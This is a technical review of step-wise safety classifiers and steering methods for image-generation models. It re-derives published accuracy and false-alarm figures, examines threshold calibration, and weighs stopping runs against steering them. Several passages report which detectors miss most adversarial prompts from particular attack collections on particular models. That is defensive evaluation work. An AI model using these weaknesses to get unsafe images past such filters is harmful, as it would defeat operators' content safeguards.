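For Stable Diffusion 3.5, FlowGuard's accuracy of 0.8049, precision of 0.8547 and recall of 0.6504 imply that about 42% of the test images were unsafe (0.1951 errors per image divided by 0.4602 errors per unsafe image). A filter that flagged every image would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.42 and an F1 of about 0.60.

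The table applies the same calculation to all nine models. Only recall and FlowGuard's F1 are printed results. The other columns are calculated from them and from the printed accuracy and precision.

| Image model | Used in training | Unsafe share | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | Yes | 55% | 94% | 21% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Flux 1 | Yes | 44% | 92% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
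| Flux 2 | Yes | 45% | 90% | 16% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 57% | 89% | 18% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 50% | 88% | 8% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | No | 54% | 66% | 16% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-Image | No | 71% | 87% | 28% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Z-Image | No | 44% | 85% | 8% | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 42% | 65% | 8% | 0.74 | 0.60 |

FlowGuard's highest F1 on an unfamiliar model was 0.88, on Qwen-Image, but flagging every picture would score 0.83 there, and FlowGuard flagged more than a quarter of the harmless pictures. Its result on Z-Image is more impressive, because recall is nearly as high and the false-positive rate is much lower. On Stable Diffusion XL, its F1 is only slightly above the score for flagging everything, but the benefit is clearer in accuracy, which is 74% for FlowGuard and 54% for flagging everything.

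The rows for the competing filters contain errors. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Falconsai's row implies that 57.6% of the pictures were unsafe, while the rows for FlowGuard and LlavaGuard both imply 42.4%. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the safe and unsafe labels were swapped in Falconsai's row. That row's recall of 1 and F1 of 0.731 are therefore not reliable evidence that FlowGuard, with an F1 of 0.739, is barely better than flagging every picture.

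The likely explanation is that Falconsai passed every picture and that the table's scores measure how well it recognised safe ones. Its rows for Flux 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and Z-Image also fit this explanation. On these models, Falconsai probably missed every unsafe picture, although the table lists its recall as 100%. Its rows for the other five models match neither the share of safe pictures nor the share of unsafe ones.

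The results for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B have similar problems. On seven image models, they are consistent with the other rows only if "safe" was treated as the positive class, and on the other two only if precision and recall were swapped. LlavaGuard's results are consistent with FlowGuard's on all nine models, so that comparison is more trustworthy. LlavaGuard's F1 ranged from 0 to 0.73, and FlowGuard scored higher on every model. The abstract's claim that FlowGuard improves F1 by more than 30% over existing methods depends partly on the faulty rows.

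FlowGuard's F1 is about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested and rises to 0.95 as the picture becomes clearer, because the classifier does not use the prompt and relies on the picture alone. An operator who checks at step 20 instead of at the end can stop generation sooner but accepts more errors.

### One prompt with several seeds

Even when the labels describe the finished picture, a classifier can score well by recognising prompts that usually produce unsafe ones. This could inflate scores on Wukong-demons, where about 54% of pictures were unsafe and about 90% of prompts gave at least one unsafe picture in ten.

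Those figures would fit a dataset in which 50% of the prompts give ten unsafe pictures out of ten, 40% give exactly one, and 10% give none. A classifier given only the prompt could flag every run from the first group and pass the rest. It would miss one picture in ten for 40% of the prompts, or 4% of all pictures, for an accuracy of 96%. The real data are surely less neatly divided, but Wukong's 94.5% doesn't rule out that it mostly recognises prompts.

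A better test would use only prompts that produce both safe and unsafe images. For each prompt, it would check whether the classifier scores an unsafe run higher than a safe one. A classifier that responds only to the prompt would be right half the time, while one that responds to the forming image should do better.

By the same arithmetic, at least 40% of the Wukong-demons prompts and at least 56% of the I2P prompts must have produced both safe and unsafe images. Liu and colleagues therefore have suitable prompts for this test, but they evaluated Wukong with only one random seed per prompt. FlowGuard's dataset has only one run for each combination of prompt and model. In the tests of IGD and CSTI, only the prompts are labelled, so the results can't show whether a classifier can tell which seeds give unsafe images.

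The test would need pictures that clearly differ. Liu and colleagues give an example where the same romantic prompt produces two pictures of hands, one labelled harmless and the other sexual. GPT-4o-mini described the hands in the second only as suggesting intimate or potentially sexual themes. A classifier that scored both pictures the same would be wrong according to the labels, though many people would agree with it.

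An operator could run this test on its own model at little expense, using perhaps 100 prompts near the limits of its policy, ten seeds for each, and human labels for the resulting 1,000 images. If a step-wise classifier can't distinguish the safe runs from the unsafe ones, a good prompt filter trained on the same labels might work as well, and it would run before generation starts.

### Moving to another image model

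The performance of IGD and Wukong hardly changes across the older Stable Diffusion models. IGD's average accuracy on plain prompts was about 90% with versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. Wukong's AUROC on its own test set was between 0.95 and 0.96 with versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL.

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* retests both, alongside CSTI, on a wider range of models. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each caught at a 5% false-positive rate, with nudity and violence weighted equally.

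| Image model | IGD | Wukong | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 90.8% | 84.2% | 94.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.1% | 86.9% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 83.8% | 80.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 75.9% | 77.6% | 92.4% |
| Z-Image | 79.8% | 76.2% | 95.8% |

All three beat the prompt filters, which averaged between 25 and 43% in the same test. A fourth detector, taken from a steering method called Detect-and-Guide, caught between 43 and 60%.

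The averages include some very weak results. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, IGD caught 90% of the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts but only 36% of those in the Custom collection. On Z-Image, IGD caught 37% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. Wukong caught 96% of the same prompts but only 48% of those in Custom. Even CSTI caught only 78% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. An attacker needs only one kind of prompt that works, so an operator should check the result for the worst collection as well as the average.

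IGD's performance may decline because its input is much larger on the bigger models. At the image sizes in the retest, the predicted noise consists of 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 65,536 in Stable Diffusion XL and 262,144 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A fully connected network that reads all of them has far more weights to fit on the larger models, and IGD's original training set contained only 2,800 prompts. CSTI condenses its measurements to 128 numbers on every model before classifying them, which may be why its performance changes so little.

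Part of Wukong's decline could reflect correct predictions. The retest counts failed attacks as unsafe, and the older attacks seem to fail more often on newer models. If a classifier correctly predicted that such an image would be harmless, it would let the run continue, and this would be counted as an error. The researchers also had to adapt Wukong to the joint attention layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5, so its result there depends on how well they adapted it.

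CSTI's developers chose the prompts, decided to count failed attacks as unsafe, and adapted the rival methods to new models. Their retest suggests that IGD's and Wukong's original scores don't carry over unchanged, but the ranking that puts CSTI first needs independent confirmation. The comparison didn't include FlowGuard or InGuard. Yang, Fan and colleagues left IGD and Wukong out of their own test because they considered them impossible to reproduce at the time. The published scores therefore can't be combined into a ranking of all five methods.

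CSTI trains separate detectors for each model, so its steady results show that the training procedure works on different models. FlowGuard's task is harder because its shared classifier has to work on image models it wasn't trained on. Its results on those models vary in ways that would be hard to predict from the models' names. It caught 85% of the unsafe images from Z-Image, even though its training set included no closely related model. It caught only 65% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5, even though it had trained on version 3 and caught 88% there. An operator who upgrades an image model should therefore retest the classifier before relying on it, even if the new model is only a revision of the old one.

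## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms and savings

A step-wise classifier gives each run a score, and the operator has to choose the score at which the program stops the run. FlowGuard and Wukong both use 0.5, but what a score of 0.5 means depends on how common unsafe images were in training. FlowGuard's training procedure presents safe and unsafe images equally often, according to Yang, Fan and colleagues. Suppose its scores were accurate probabilities for that mixture. If a share $u$ of real requests is unsafe, a score $s$ then corresponds to a probability $p$, where

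$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{u}{1-u}$$

If 1% of requests are unsafe, a run that scores 0.5 has a 1% chance of being unsafe. The score must reach 0.99 before an unsafe image is as likely as a harmless one.

Liu and colleagues found that Wukong's F1 on their own dataset stayed above 0.88 for any threshold between 0.4 and 0.7. But F1 depends on the share of unsafe images, so this doesn't show that a threshold of 0.5 suits a service where unsafe images are rare.

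### Calibration on harmless requests

CSTI sets its threshold with a separate collection of harmless prompts. After training a detector, the researchers run it on $n = 200$ harmless prompts that it hasn't seen and store the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. They then rank each new score $s$ among them:

$$r(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of stored scores} \ge s}{n+1}$$

The program stops the run if $r(s) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate the operator will accept. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* uses 7.5%. If three stored scores are at least as high as the new one, $r$ is 4/201, or 2%, so the run stops. If 40 are, $r$ is about 20% and the run continues. The program stops the run if no more than 14 stored scores are at least as high as the new one, because 15/201 is just under 7.5%.

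The rule comes with a guarantee. If a new request is harmless and comes from the same source as the 200 stored ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The rule stops only the top 15, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 15/201. This holds however bad the classifier is. (One that gave random scores would also flag about 7.5% of harmless requests, but it would catch only 7.5% of the unsafe ones.)

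The guarantee holds only if future harmless requests resemble the calibration set. They may not when a service opens in a new country, or in October, when many people want pictures of fake blood. The guarantee also applies only to the average over possible calibration sets. With a single set of 200, the true false-alarm rate can easily differ from the target by two percentage points, since its standard deviation is about 1.8 points. A set of 2,000 would reduce the standard deviation to 0.6 points.

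CSTI's results suggest that the condition is easy to break. All its single-step versions exceeded the 7.5% target on the test prompts. Chance could explain the 10.4% at step 15, but the 15.9% at step 5 is more than three standard deviations above the target even for a single detector tested on 300 prompts. The test prompts probably differed from the calibration prompts in some way that affected the early scores. The combined version stayed below the target, at 4.2%, but it used the same two sets of prompts, so its guarantee was no more secure than theirs.

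An operator who wants very few false alarms needs a larger calibration set. The smallest possible value of $r$ is $1/(n+1)$, so with 200 examples and a target below about 0.5%, the program would never stop a run. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples. The calibration examples also have to be harmless. If an operator calibrates on unlabelled traffic in which 1% of requests are unsafe, most of the highest scores may belong to unsafe runs, and a threshold meant to flag the top 1% would let many of those runs through.

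### One million requests

Suppose a service receives one million requests, 1% of them unsafe, and its classifier matches CSTI's headline result of 94.5% detection at a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 9,450 of the 10,000 unsafe requests and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 9,450 / 58,950, or 16%, which means about five in six flags are wrong.

The next table shows the same calculation with lower false-positive rates. The detection rate is kept the same, which is optimistic because raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would also let more unsafe requests through.

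| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,450 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1% | 9,450 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9,450 | 990 | 91% |

The 1% share of unsafe requests is an assumption. An operator would have to estimate the real share by labelling a random sample. If the real share were 0.1%, precision at a 5% false-positive rate would fall to about 2%.

Setting a classifier to catch nearly all unsafe prompts produces far more false alarms. In the test by Yang, Huang and colleagues, IGD had a 26.1% false-positive rate when it was set to catch 95% of plain unsafe prompts. At that rate, the same million requests would produce more than 258,000 false alarms, and precision would be 3.5%.

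The published tests are too small to show whether any of these classifiers could work at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. CSTI's evaluation used 300 harmless prompts. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its actual false-positive rate could be 1%, because a detector with that rate has about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 300. To support a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

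When five out of six flags are wrong, a flag may justify withholding one picture, but it is weak evidence about the person who asked for it. An operator who suspended accounts after a single flag would mostly suspend innocent customers.

### Repeated checks

A classifier that checks a run several times has several chances to raise a false alarm. If each of three independent checks flags 5% of harmless runs and one flag is enough to stop, the program stops

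$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14.3\%$$

of harmless runs. Checks on the same run aren't independent, because a picture that looks suspicious at step 20 will probably still look suspicious at step 25. The true figure therefore lies somewhere between 5%, if all three checks flag the same runs, and 15%, if they never overlap.

FlowGuard works this way, but its main test scored only step 20, with false-positive rates of 8 to 28%. Adding checks at other steps with the same threshold can only raise those rates, though perhaps not by much, because FlowGuard's training penalises scores that change between steps.

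The solution is to calibrate the checks together. The operator runs all the planned checks on each harmless example, stores only the highest score from each run, and ranks the highest score of a new run among those. The guarantee then covers the whole run, however the checks are related. The threshold will be higher than for a single check, so each check will catch somewhat less. CSTI avoids the problem by combining its three steps into one score.

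But CSTI uses a separate detector for each concept, which raises the false-alarm rate just as repeated checks do. Two detectors with a false-positive rate of 5% each could together stop up to 10% of harmless requests, and seven independent ones would stop about 30%. Published rates for single detectors don't include this increase, but Wukong's rates do, because Wukong compares the highest of its seven probabilities with one threshold.

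### Harmless prompts that sound risky

False refusals can also be spread unevenly across customers. At a false-positive rate of 5%, someone who illustrates crime novels may have more than one harmless request in 20 refused, while someone who designs kitchens may never have one refused.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests such cases with 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, in nine categories including privacy, copyright, violence and sexual content. One is a request for a picture of a Minecraft tutorial about blowing up buildings with fireworks. A language model wrote the prompts and removed any it classified as harmful. The researchers then kept those that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. People checked samples from each category and agreed that over 92% of the prompts were harmless.

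They tested five image systems on a smaller version, with 200 prompts per category, and on a matching set of harmful prompts. In the table, a safe response is either a refusal or a harmless picture.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe response |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT's website | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
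| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |

The top and bottom rows fit the trade-off between safety and usefulness that Cheng and colleagues describe. But DALL·E 3 through the API refused fewer harmless prompts than FLUX1.1 Pro and Imagen 3 and still gave more safe responses, so better filters can improve both. In the illegal-activities category, FLUX1.1 Pro refused a larger share of harmless prompts (72.5%) than of harmful ones (58.4%). These 2025 results are for whole products, and their makers may have changed the filters since.

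*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* used the smaller version to compare detectors. It set aside 200 prompts to adapt the detectors that need training and tested all of them on the other 1,600. These are the shares of harmless prompts that each detector flagged:

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (NSFW-T) | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| GuardT2I | 32.5% | 26.1% |
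| Wukong | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Latent Guard | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| IGD | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| Detect-and-Guide, detector only | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| CSTI | 5.3% | 8.3% |

The text classifier flagged more than a third of these harmless prompts, about seven times as many as CSTI on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The comparison favours CSTI, IGD and Wukong because they, unlike the text classifier, were adapted using 200 similar examples. Detect-and-Guide's detector also did well, but it had caught only about half of the unsafe prompts in the main test, and a detector that rarely flags anything will raise few false alarms. The OVERT test measured only false alarms, so it doesn't show how many unsafe prompts the adapted detectors would still catch.

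CSTI's overall false-alarm rates may also understate how often it flags harmless prompts related to sex or violence. Sexual content and violence are the only two of OVERT's nine categories that match the concepts CSTI's detectors cover, and a nudity detector is unlikely to flag a prompt about a company's tax records. If the 200 adaptation prompts came evenly from all categories, about 356 of the 1,600 test prompts belonged to the two relevant ones. In the worst case, where all the false alarms fell on those 356 prompts, CSTI would have flagged 24% of them on the older model and 37% on the newer one. An operator should therefore measure false alarms separately for each kind of harmless request that resembles what its policy prohibits.

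Some of these flags may have been correct, because a harmless prompt can still produce a harmful picture. Cheng and colleagues had three vision-language models judge the pictures, and by majority vote 10.8% of OVERT's harmless prompts led to a harmful picture on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. For sexual content and violence, the figure was 6%.

### What early stopping saves

Researchers often justify step-wise classifiers on the grounds that they save computation. The saving is large when the program stops a request. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* measured how long five image models took to run all 50 steps and how long they took when CSTI stopped the run after step 15.

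| Image model | Full run | Stopped after step 15 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.7 s | 0.8 s | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.4 s | 0.7 s | 70% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.6 s | 1.9 s | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.2 s | 8.2 s | 61% |
| Z-Image | 62.4 s | 23.5 s | 62% |

Most requests are safe. If 1% are unsafe, the classifier catches 94.5% of those, and each correct stop saves 61 to 72% of that image's computation, then correct stops save 0.6 to 0.7% of all computation (0.01 × 0.945 × 0.61 to 0.01 × 0.945 × 0.72).

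At a 5% false-positive rate, the program mistakenly stops 4.95% of all requests. This avoids another 3.0 to 3.6% of the computation, far more than the correct stops do, but only by refusing customers who did nothing wrong. If each of them tries again once and succeeds, the abandoned runs add 1.4 to 1.9% to the total computation, which outweighs the savings from the correct stops.

The classifier adds time to every request. Liu and colleagues report that Wukong can stop a run in about 1.9 seconds, while generating the whole image and then filtering it takes over 10 seconds. They call this a speedup of more than five times, but it applies only to runs that Wukong stops. By their timings, one check takes 0.124 seconds and one denoising step takes 0.140 seconds. Stopping a 50-step run at step 10 saves about 6.1 seconds. If 1% of requests are unsafe and Wukong catches them all, it saves an average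 of 0.06 seconds per request, about half the time the check takes. Ignoring false alarms, Wukong saves time overall only if more than about 2% of requests are unsafe.

Wukong could save more if it replaced a slow output filter, but then nothing would check the finished picture. CSTI's check probably takes less computation, although the CSTI paper doesn't report how long a monitored run takes when it isn't stopped early.

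In FlowGuard, Yang, Fan and colleagues compare their linear decoder with the usual one and report that decoding time fell from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and peak memory by over 97%. This shows that checking previews needn't take much time or memory, but it doesn't show that checking saves anything compared with no check. The 8.1 seconds also looks high for decoding a single image, since a complete run of Stable Diffusion 1.5, including the final decoding, took 2.4 seconds in CSTI's test on different hardware, so the figure may cover many decoded steps. Repeated decoding still adds computation, and *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* avoids most of it during training by scoring latents directly.

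Memory savings help even less in practice, because the server still needs enough memory to finish the requests that pass, so the operator can't use a smaller graphics processor. When CSTI stopped Stable Diffusion XL early, peak memory fell from 18.5 to 7.1 GiB, presumably because the decoder never ran, but peak memory didn't change on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium or Z-Image. CSTI's monitoring added almost no memory.

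### Models that need few steps

All these savings shrink when the image model is fast. A distilled image model learns to produce in a few steps what a slower model produces in many. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell, for example, can finish in four steps.

If a four-step model had the timings that Liu and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion XL, a full run would take about 1.4 seconds, more than half of it for setup and decoding. A Wukong check would add 9% to that time. Stopping an unsafe request during step 2 would save about 0.8 seconds, so the check would save as much time as it adds only if at least 16% of requests were unsafe. If the model doesn't use guidance, each extra pass that CSTI needs would add a quarter to the denoising work.

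The published tests of IGD, CSTI and FlowGuard all used runs of 50 steps. The best evidence for faster models comes from *InGuard*, which tested its latent classifier on Z-Image-Turbo. In its example, the decoded clean estimate shows a recognisable scene by the third or fourth of nine steps, while the noisy latent is still hard to read. The classifier runs after the fourth step, so stopping there skips five of the nine steps, or 55.6%. *InGuard* notes that this figure measures steps, not time, and that the classifier adds computation. None of these detectors has a published result on a four-step model.

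On a model that fast, an output filter can check the finished image less than a second after a step-wise classifier would have stopped the run, so a step-wise classifier is worth adding only if it catches images the output filter misses or if the operator must not produce unsafe images at all.

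## Steering the image instead of stopping it

When a step-wise classifier flags a run, the operator can stop the run, let it finish and send the picture to an output filter, or steer it. Steering means changing the remaining denoising steps so the picture moves away from unsafe content. The best response depends on how likely the flag is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

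| Response | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No finished unsafe picture exists, and the operator saves the remaining steps | The user loses a harmless picture |
| Finish and check | The unsafe picture exists on the server, and the output filter may miss it | The user usually gets the picture unchanged |
| Steer | The picture often becomes safe, but not always | The user gets a picture, possibly an altered one |

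Stopping makes most sense for content that is illegal to produce, or when the score is so high that a mistake is unlikely.

When a flag is doubtful, it makes sense to finish the run, because the output filter can then judge a clear picture instead of a blurred preview. Most services check every finished picture anyway, but a flag lets the operator use a slower, more accurate filter on the suspicious ones. At CSTI's headline rates, with 1% of requests unsafe, about 6% of all pictures would go to the slower filter.

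Steering is useful when a request has an acceptable version that the user might still want. It takes extra computation, whereas stopping a run saves some. An operator could also stop the runs with the highest scores and steer those with intermediate scores, much as InGuard does with prompts. Researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another, not with stopping the same runs, so there is little direct evidence for choosing between steering and stopping.

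### Subtracting an unsafe direction

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced this kind of steering in 2022, in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD). To the two network runs of classifier-free guidance, SLD adds a third, with a list of 20 unsafe terms such as "violence" and "nudity" in place of the prompt, and pushes the prediction away from the result:

$$\hat e_{\text{safe}} = \hat e_{\text{empty}} + s\,\big[(\hat e_{\text{prompt}} - \hat e_{\text{empty}}) - \mu\,(\hat e_{\text{unsafe}} - \hat e_{\text{empty}})\big]$$

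The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\; k\,|\hat e_{\text{prompt}} - \hat e_{\text{unsafe}}|) & \text{if } \hat e_{\text{prompt}} - \hat e_{\text{unsafe}} < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(The published formula has a maximum in place of this minimum, but the accompanying text describes a cap at 1.)

Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for one entry with the empty prompt and 0.6 with the user's prompt. At a guidance scale of 5, ordinary guidance gives 1.0. If the unsafe terms give 0.7, SLD's strong setting, with $k$ = 2,000 and $\lambda$ = 0.025, makes $\mu$ equal to 1. The result is then 0.5 + 5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = 0. If the unsafe terms give 0.55, the prediction for the user's prompt is higher by 0.05, which is above $\lambda$, so SLD leaves the entry at 1.0.

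SLD also carries over part of its earlier corrections from step to step, and most settings make no corrections in the first few steps, to preserve the layout. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures from each of the 4,703 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked them with two image classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet. They also computed FID on pictures generated from harmless COCO captions. FID measures how far the overall statistics of generated pictures are from those of real photographs, so lower is better.

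| Setting | Steps before steering starts | Pictures classified as unsafe | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 9% | 18.76 |

Many of the remaining 9% may be harmless, because the classifiers' false-positive rate is about that high. But *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5, fewer prompts and different classifiers, found that 23% of pictures were still unsafe at the maximum setting, or 25% when Q16 classified them. An operator should therefore measure the effect on its own model.

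Schramowski and colleagues also asked people to compare steered and unsteered pictures, and concluded that people slightly preferred the steered ones. About 63% rated the steered picture as better or equal in quality, but that figure doesn't by itself show a preference because it includes ties.

SLD steers every request, flagged or not, so each one needs the third network run. An operator could save most of that work by switching SLD on only after a flag. However, CSTI classifies the image after step 15, which is when SLD's weak setting starts. That setting still left 29% of pictures unsafe, partly because it starts late and partly because it makes smaller corrections. A classifier that works at step 5 would leave more time to change the picture, though it would probably raise more false alarms.

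### Correcting only part of the picture

SLD can change any part of a picture, including parts unrelated to the unsafe content. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits the correction to the region that needs it, but the method covers only sexual content.

Li, Zhang and colleagues find the region with cross-attention, which Wukong also uses for detection. They look for the positions in the image that best match the words "nude person". At first, the match spread into the background and marked a cat as nude, so they adjusted the vectors for those words using five generated pictures with nudity and three without. They trained the vectors to match only the exposed skin, which segmentation software had outlined, and left the image model unchanged.

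At each generation step, the program compares the adjusted vectors with the latent's positions and gives each position a score from 0 to 1. Positions that score at least 0.5 form the unsafe region. The program subtracts the unsafe direction only in that region, with a strength that depends on the scores and the region's size. Because it leaves the rest of the picture alone, the program can start steering earlier than SLD does without disturbing the whole layout.

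Li, Zhang and colleagues report that this approach balanced removing sexual content with following the rest of the prompt better than earlier methods did. But the program can correct only what it detects, and in CSTI's tests its detector missed about half of the unsafe prompts. The approach also seems better suited to nudity, which occupies a definite area of the image, than to a scene that is hateful because of how its parts relate.

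### Changing the text embedding

Another option is to change the vectors that represent the prompt, known as the text embedding, while the picture forms. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call their version STG. At the steps where it acts, it works as follows:

1. Run the network with the current text embedding $c$, then calculate and decode the estimated clean image $\hat x_0$.
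2. Compute a safety score $g(\hat x_0)$. For nudity, $g$ is minus the total confidence of NudeNet's detections. For violence, it is minus the picture's similarity to a description of violence, as measured by CLIP.
3. If a threshold on the score calls for a correction, work out how the score would change with each number in $c$, and move $c$ in the direction that raises it.
4. Run the network again with the new embedding and complete the step.

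The update in the third step is

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat x_0)$$

If raising one number in the embedding by 0.1 would raise the safety score by 0.02, the gradient for that number is 0.2. With a step size $\rho$ of 2, the program adds 0.4 to that number in the embedding.

The program could instead change the latent directly, but this can move the latent towards anything that satisfies the safety score, including distorted pictures. When the program changes the embedding, the network still draws what it would draw for some description. Na and colleagues tried both methods on harmless COCO captions. FID was 23.22 without steering, 26.90 after changing the latent and 22.00 after changing the embedding. Both methods made the pictures match their captions slightly less well.

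They also measured safety, compute use and similarity to the unsteered picture for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on adversarial nudity prompts. A similarity of 1 means the picture didn't change.

| Method | Pictures judged safe | Similarity to the unsteered picture | Time for four pictures | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8% | – | 15.8 s | 8 GB |
| SLD | 76% | 0.65 | 22.7 s | 14 GB |
| STG, fastest setting | 79% | 0.90 | 23.9 s | 45 GB |
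| STG, slowest setting | 92% | 0.84 | 50.8 s | 45 GB |

STG's fastest setting takes about as long as SLD and changes the picture much less, but it needs more than three times as much memory because the program has to trace the embedding's effect through the network. Storing numbers at half precision cuts memory use to 23 GB.

These safety figures may be too high, because NudeNet was used both to steer the pictures and to score them. STG could have produced pictures with nudity that NudeNet misses. Na and colleagues added a check with Falconsai, and their violence tests avoid the problem because they steered with CLIP and scored with GPT-4o. On violent adversarial prompts, the share of safe pictures rose from 4% to 77% with Stable Diffusion XL, and from 2% to 80% with LCM, a model built to generate in few steps. Similarity to the unsteered picture was 0.80 for Stable Diffusion XL but only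 0.48 for LCM, so steering changed LCM's pictures a great deal.

### Learning when to correct

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* trains a separate small network, called the policy, to set the strength of the correction at each check. Its inputs are the score from the latent probe, the small network that imitates two image checkers, and simple statistics of the latent and the predicted noise. It also has a memory of earlier checks, so it can respond to a sudden rise in the score. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy acts every fifth step and sets the strength $a$ between 0 (no change) and 1.

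Like SLD, the method computes how the prompt and a set of unsafe terms each change the predicted noise:

$$\Delta_p = \hat e_{\text{prompt}} - \hat e_{\text{empty}} \qquad \Delta_u = \hat e_{\text{unsafe}} - \hat e_{\text{empty}}$$

It corrects an entry only if both changes have the same sign and $\Delta_u$ is at least 0.05 in size. The correction $d$ then has that sign and the size of the smaller change:

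$$\hat e_{\text{safe}} = \hat e_{\text{guided}} - 3\,a\,d$$

In the SLD example, $\Delta_p$ is 0.1 and $\Delta_u$ is 0.2, so $d$ is 0.1. At full strength, the policy lowers the guided value from 1.0 to 0.7, whereas SLD lowers it to 0. With the paper's guidance scale of 7.5, a correction can remove at most 3/7.5, or 40%, of what guidance added to an entry.

The policy learns by trial and error over 20,000 runs. It earns a reward when the probe's score falls from one check to the next, and is penalized for strong corrections and for moving far from the uncorrected latent. At the end, the reward also depends on whether the picture is safe, attractive and faithful to the prompt. A version that always used half strength had a worse FID (17.21 against 15.76), so adjusting the strength seems to help somewhat.

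On ordinary I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the learned policy lowered the share of unsafe images from 41% to 21%. SAFREE, a simpler method that removes unsafe components from the text embedding, also reached 21%, and SLD reached 23%. The learned policy's advantage on these prompts is therefore mainly in image quality, where SAFREE had an FID of 17.12 and SLD 18.79.

The results are slightly inconsistent. The figures for the seven categories average 19% when weighted by the number of prompts, and 19% also appears in the test that removes parts of the method. Even a lead of two percentage points over SAFREE is only about 13 of the 647 test pictures.

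The interval between checks matters more. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, checking every sixth step instead of every fifth raised the share of unsafe images from 21% to 34%. On Stable Diffusion 3, the researchers chose to check every fourth of the 28 steps, which left 23% of images unsafe with an FID of 16.31. Checking every third step looks better, with 17% unsafe and an FID of 14.48, and it increased the time per run only from 1.15 to 1.42 seconds.

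The policy controls a single strength along a single unsafe direction. The paper acknowledges that this may not be enough for prompts that combine several kinds of harm.

### When directions for several harms conflict

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that putting seven kinds of harm in SLD's list at once can undo most of the protection. They ran SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts and changed only the categories in the list. The table shows the share of pictures classified as harmful.

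| Categories in SLD's list | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering worked very well when it targeted the category that matched the prompt. When it targeted all seven categories, nearly half of the sexual prompts still produced harmful images. Steering away from hate alone gave slightly worse results on sexual prompts than no steering.

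Xiang and colleagues attribute this to directions that partly cancel when averaged. For example, if the direction away from sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction away from hate is (−0.6, 0.8), their average is (0.2, 0.4), which pushes away from sexual content only a fifth as hard as the first direction alone.

To measure this, they define a retention ratio for each category $k$, with $g_k$ for its direction and $g_{\text{all}}$ for the combined one. The supplement to *When Safety Collides* gives a longer formula, which simplifies to the cosine of the angle between the two:

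$$r_k = \frac{g_{\text{all}} \cdot g_k}{\lVert g_{\text{all}} \rVert\,\lVert g_k \rVert}$$

In the example, the ratio for sexual content is about 0.45. On sexual prompts, Xiang and colleagues found a notably low ratio for the sexual category, and the ratios changed from step to step. Doubling the length of the combined direction would not change any of the ratios, so the measure shows that the combined direction points the wrong way, but not that it has become weaker.

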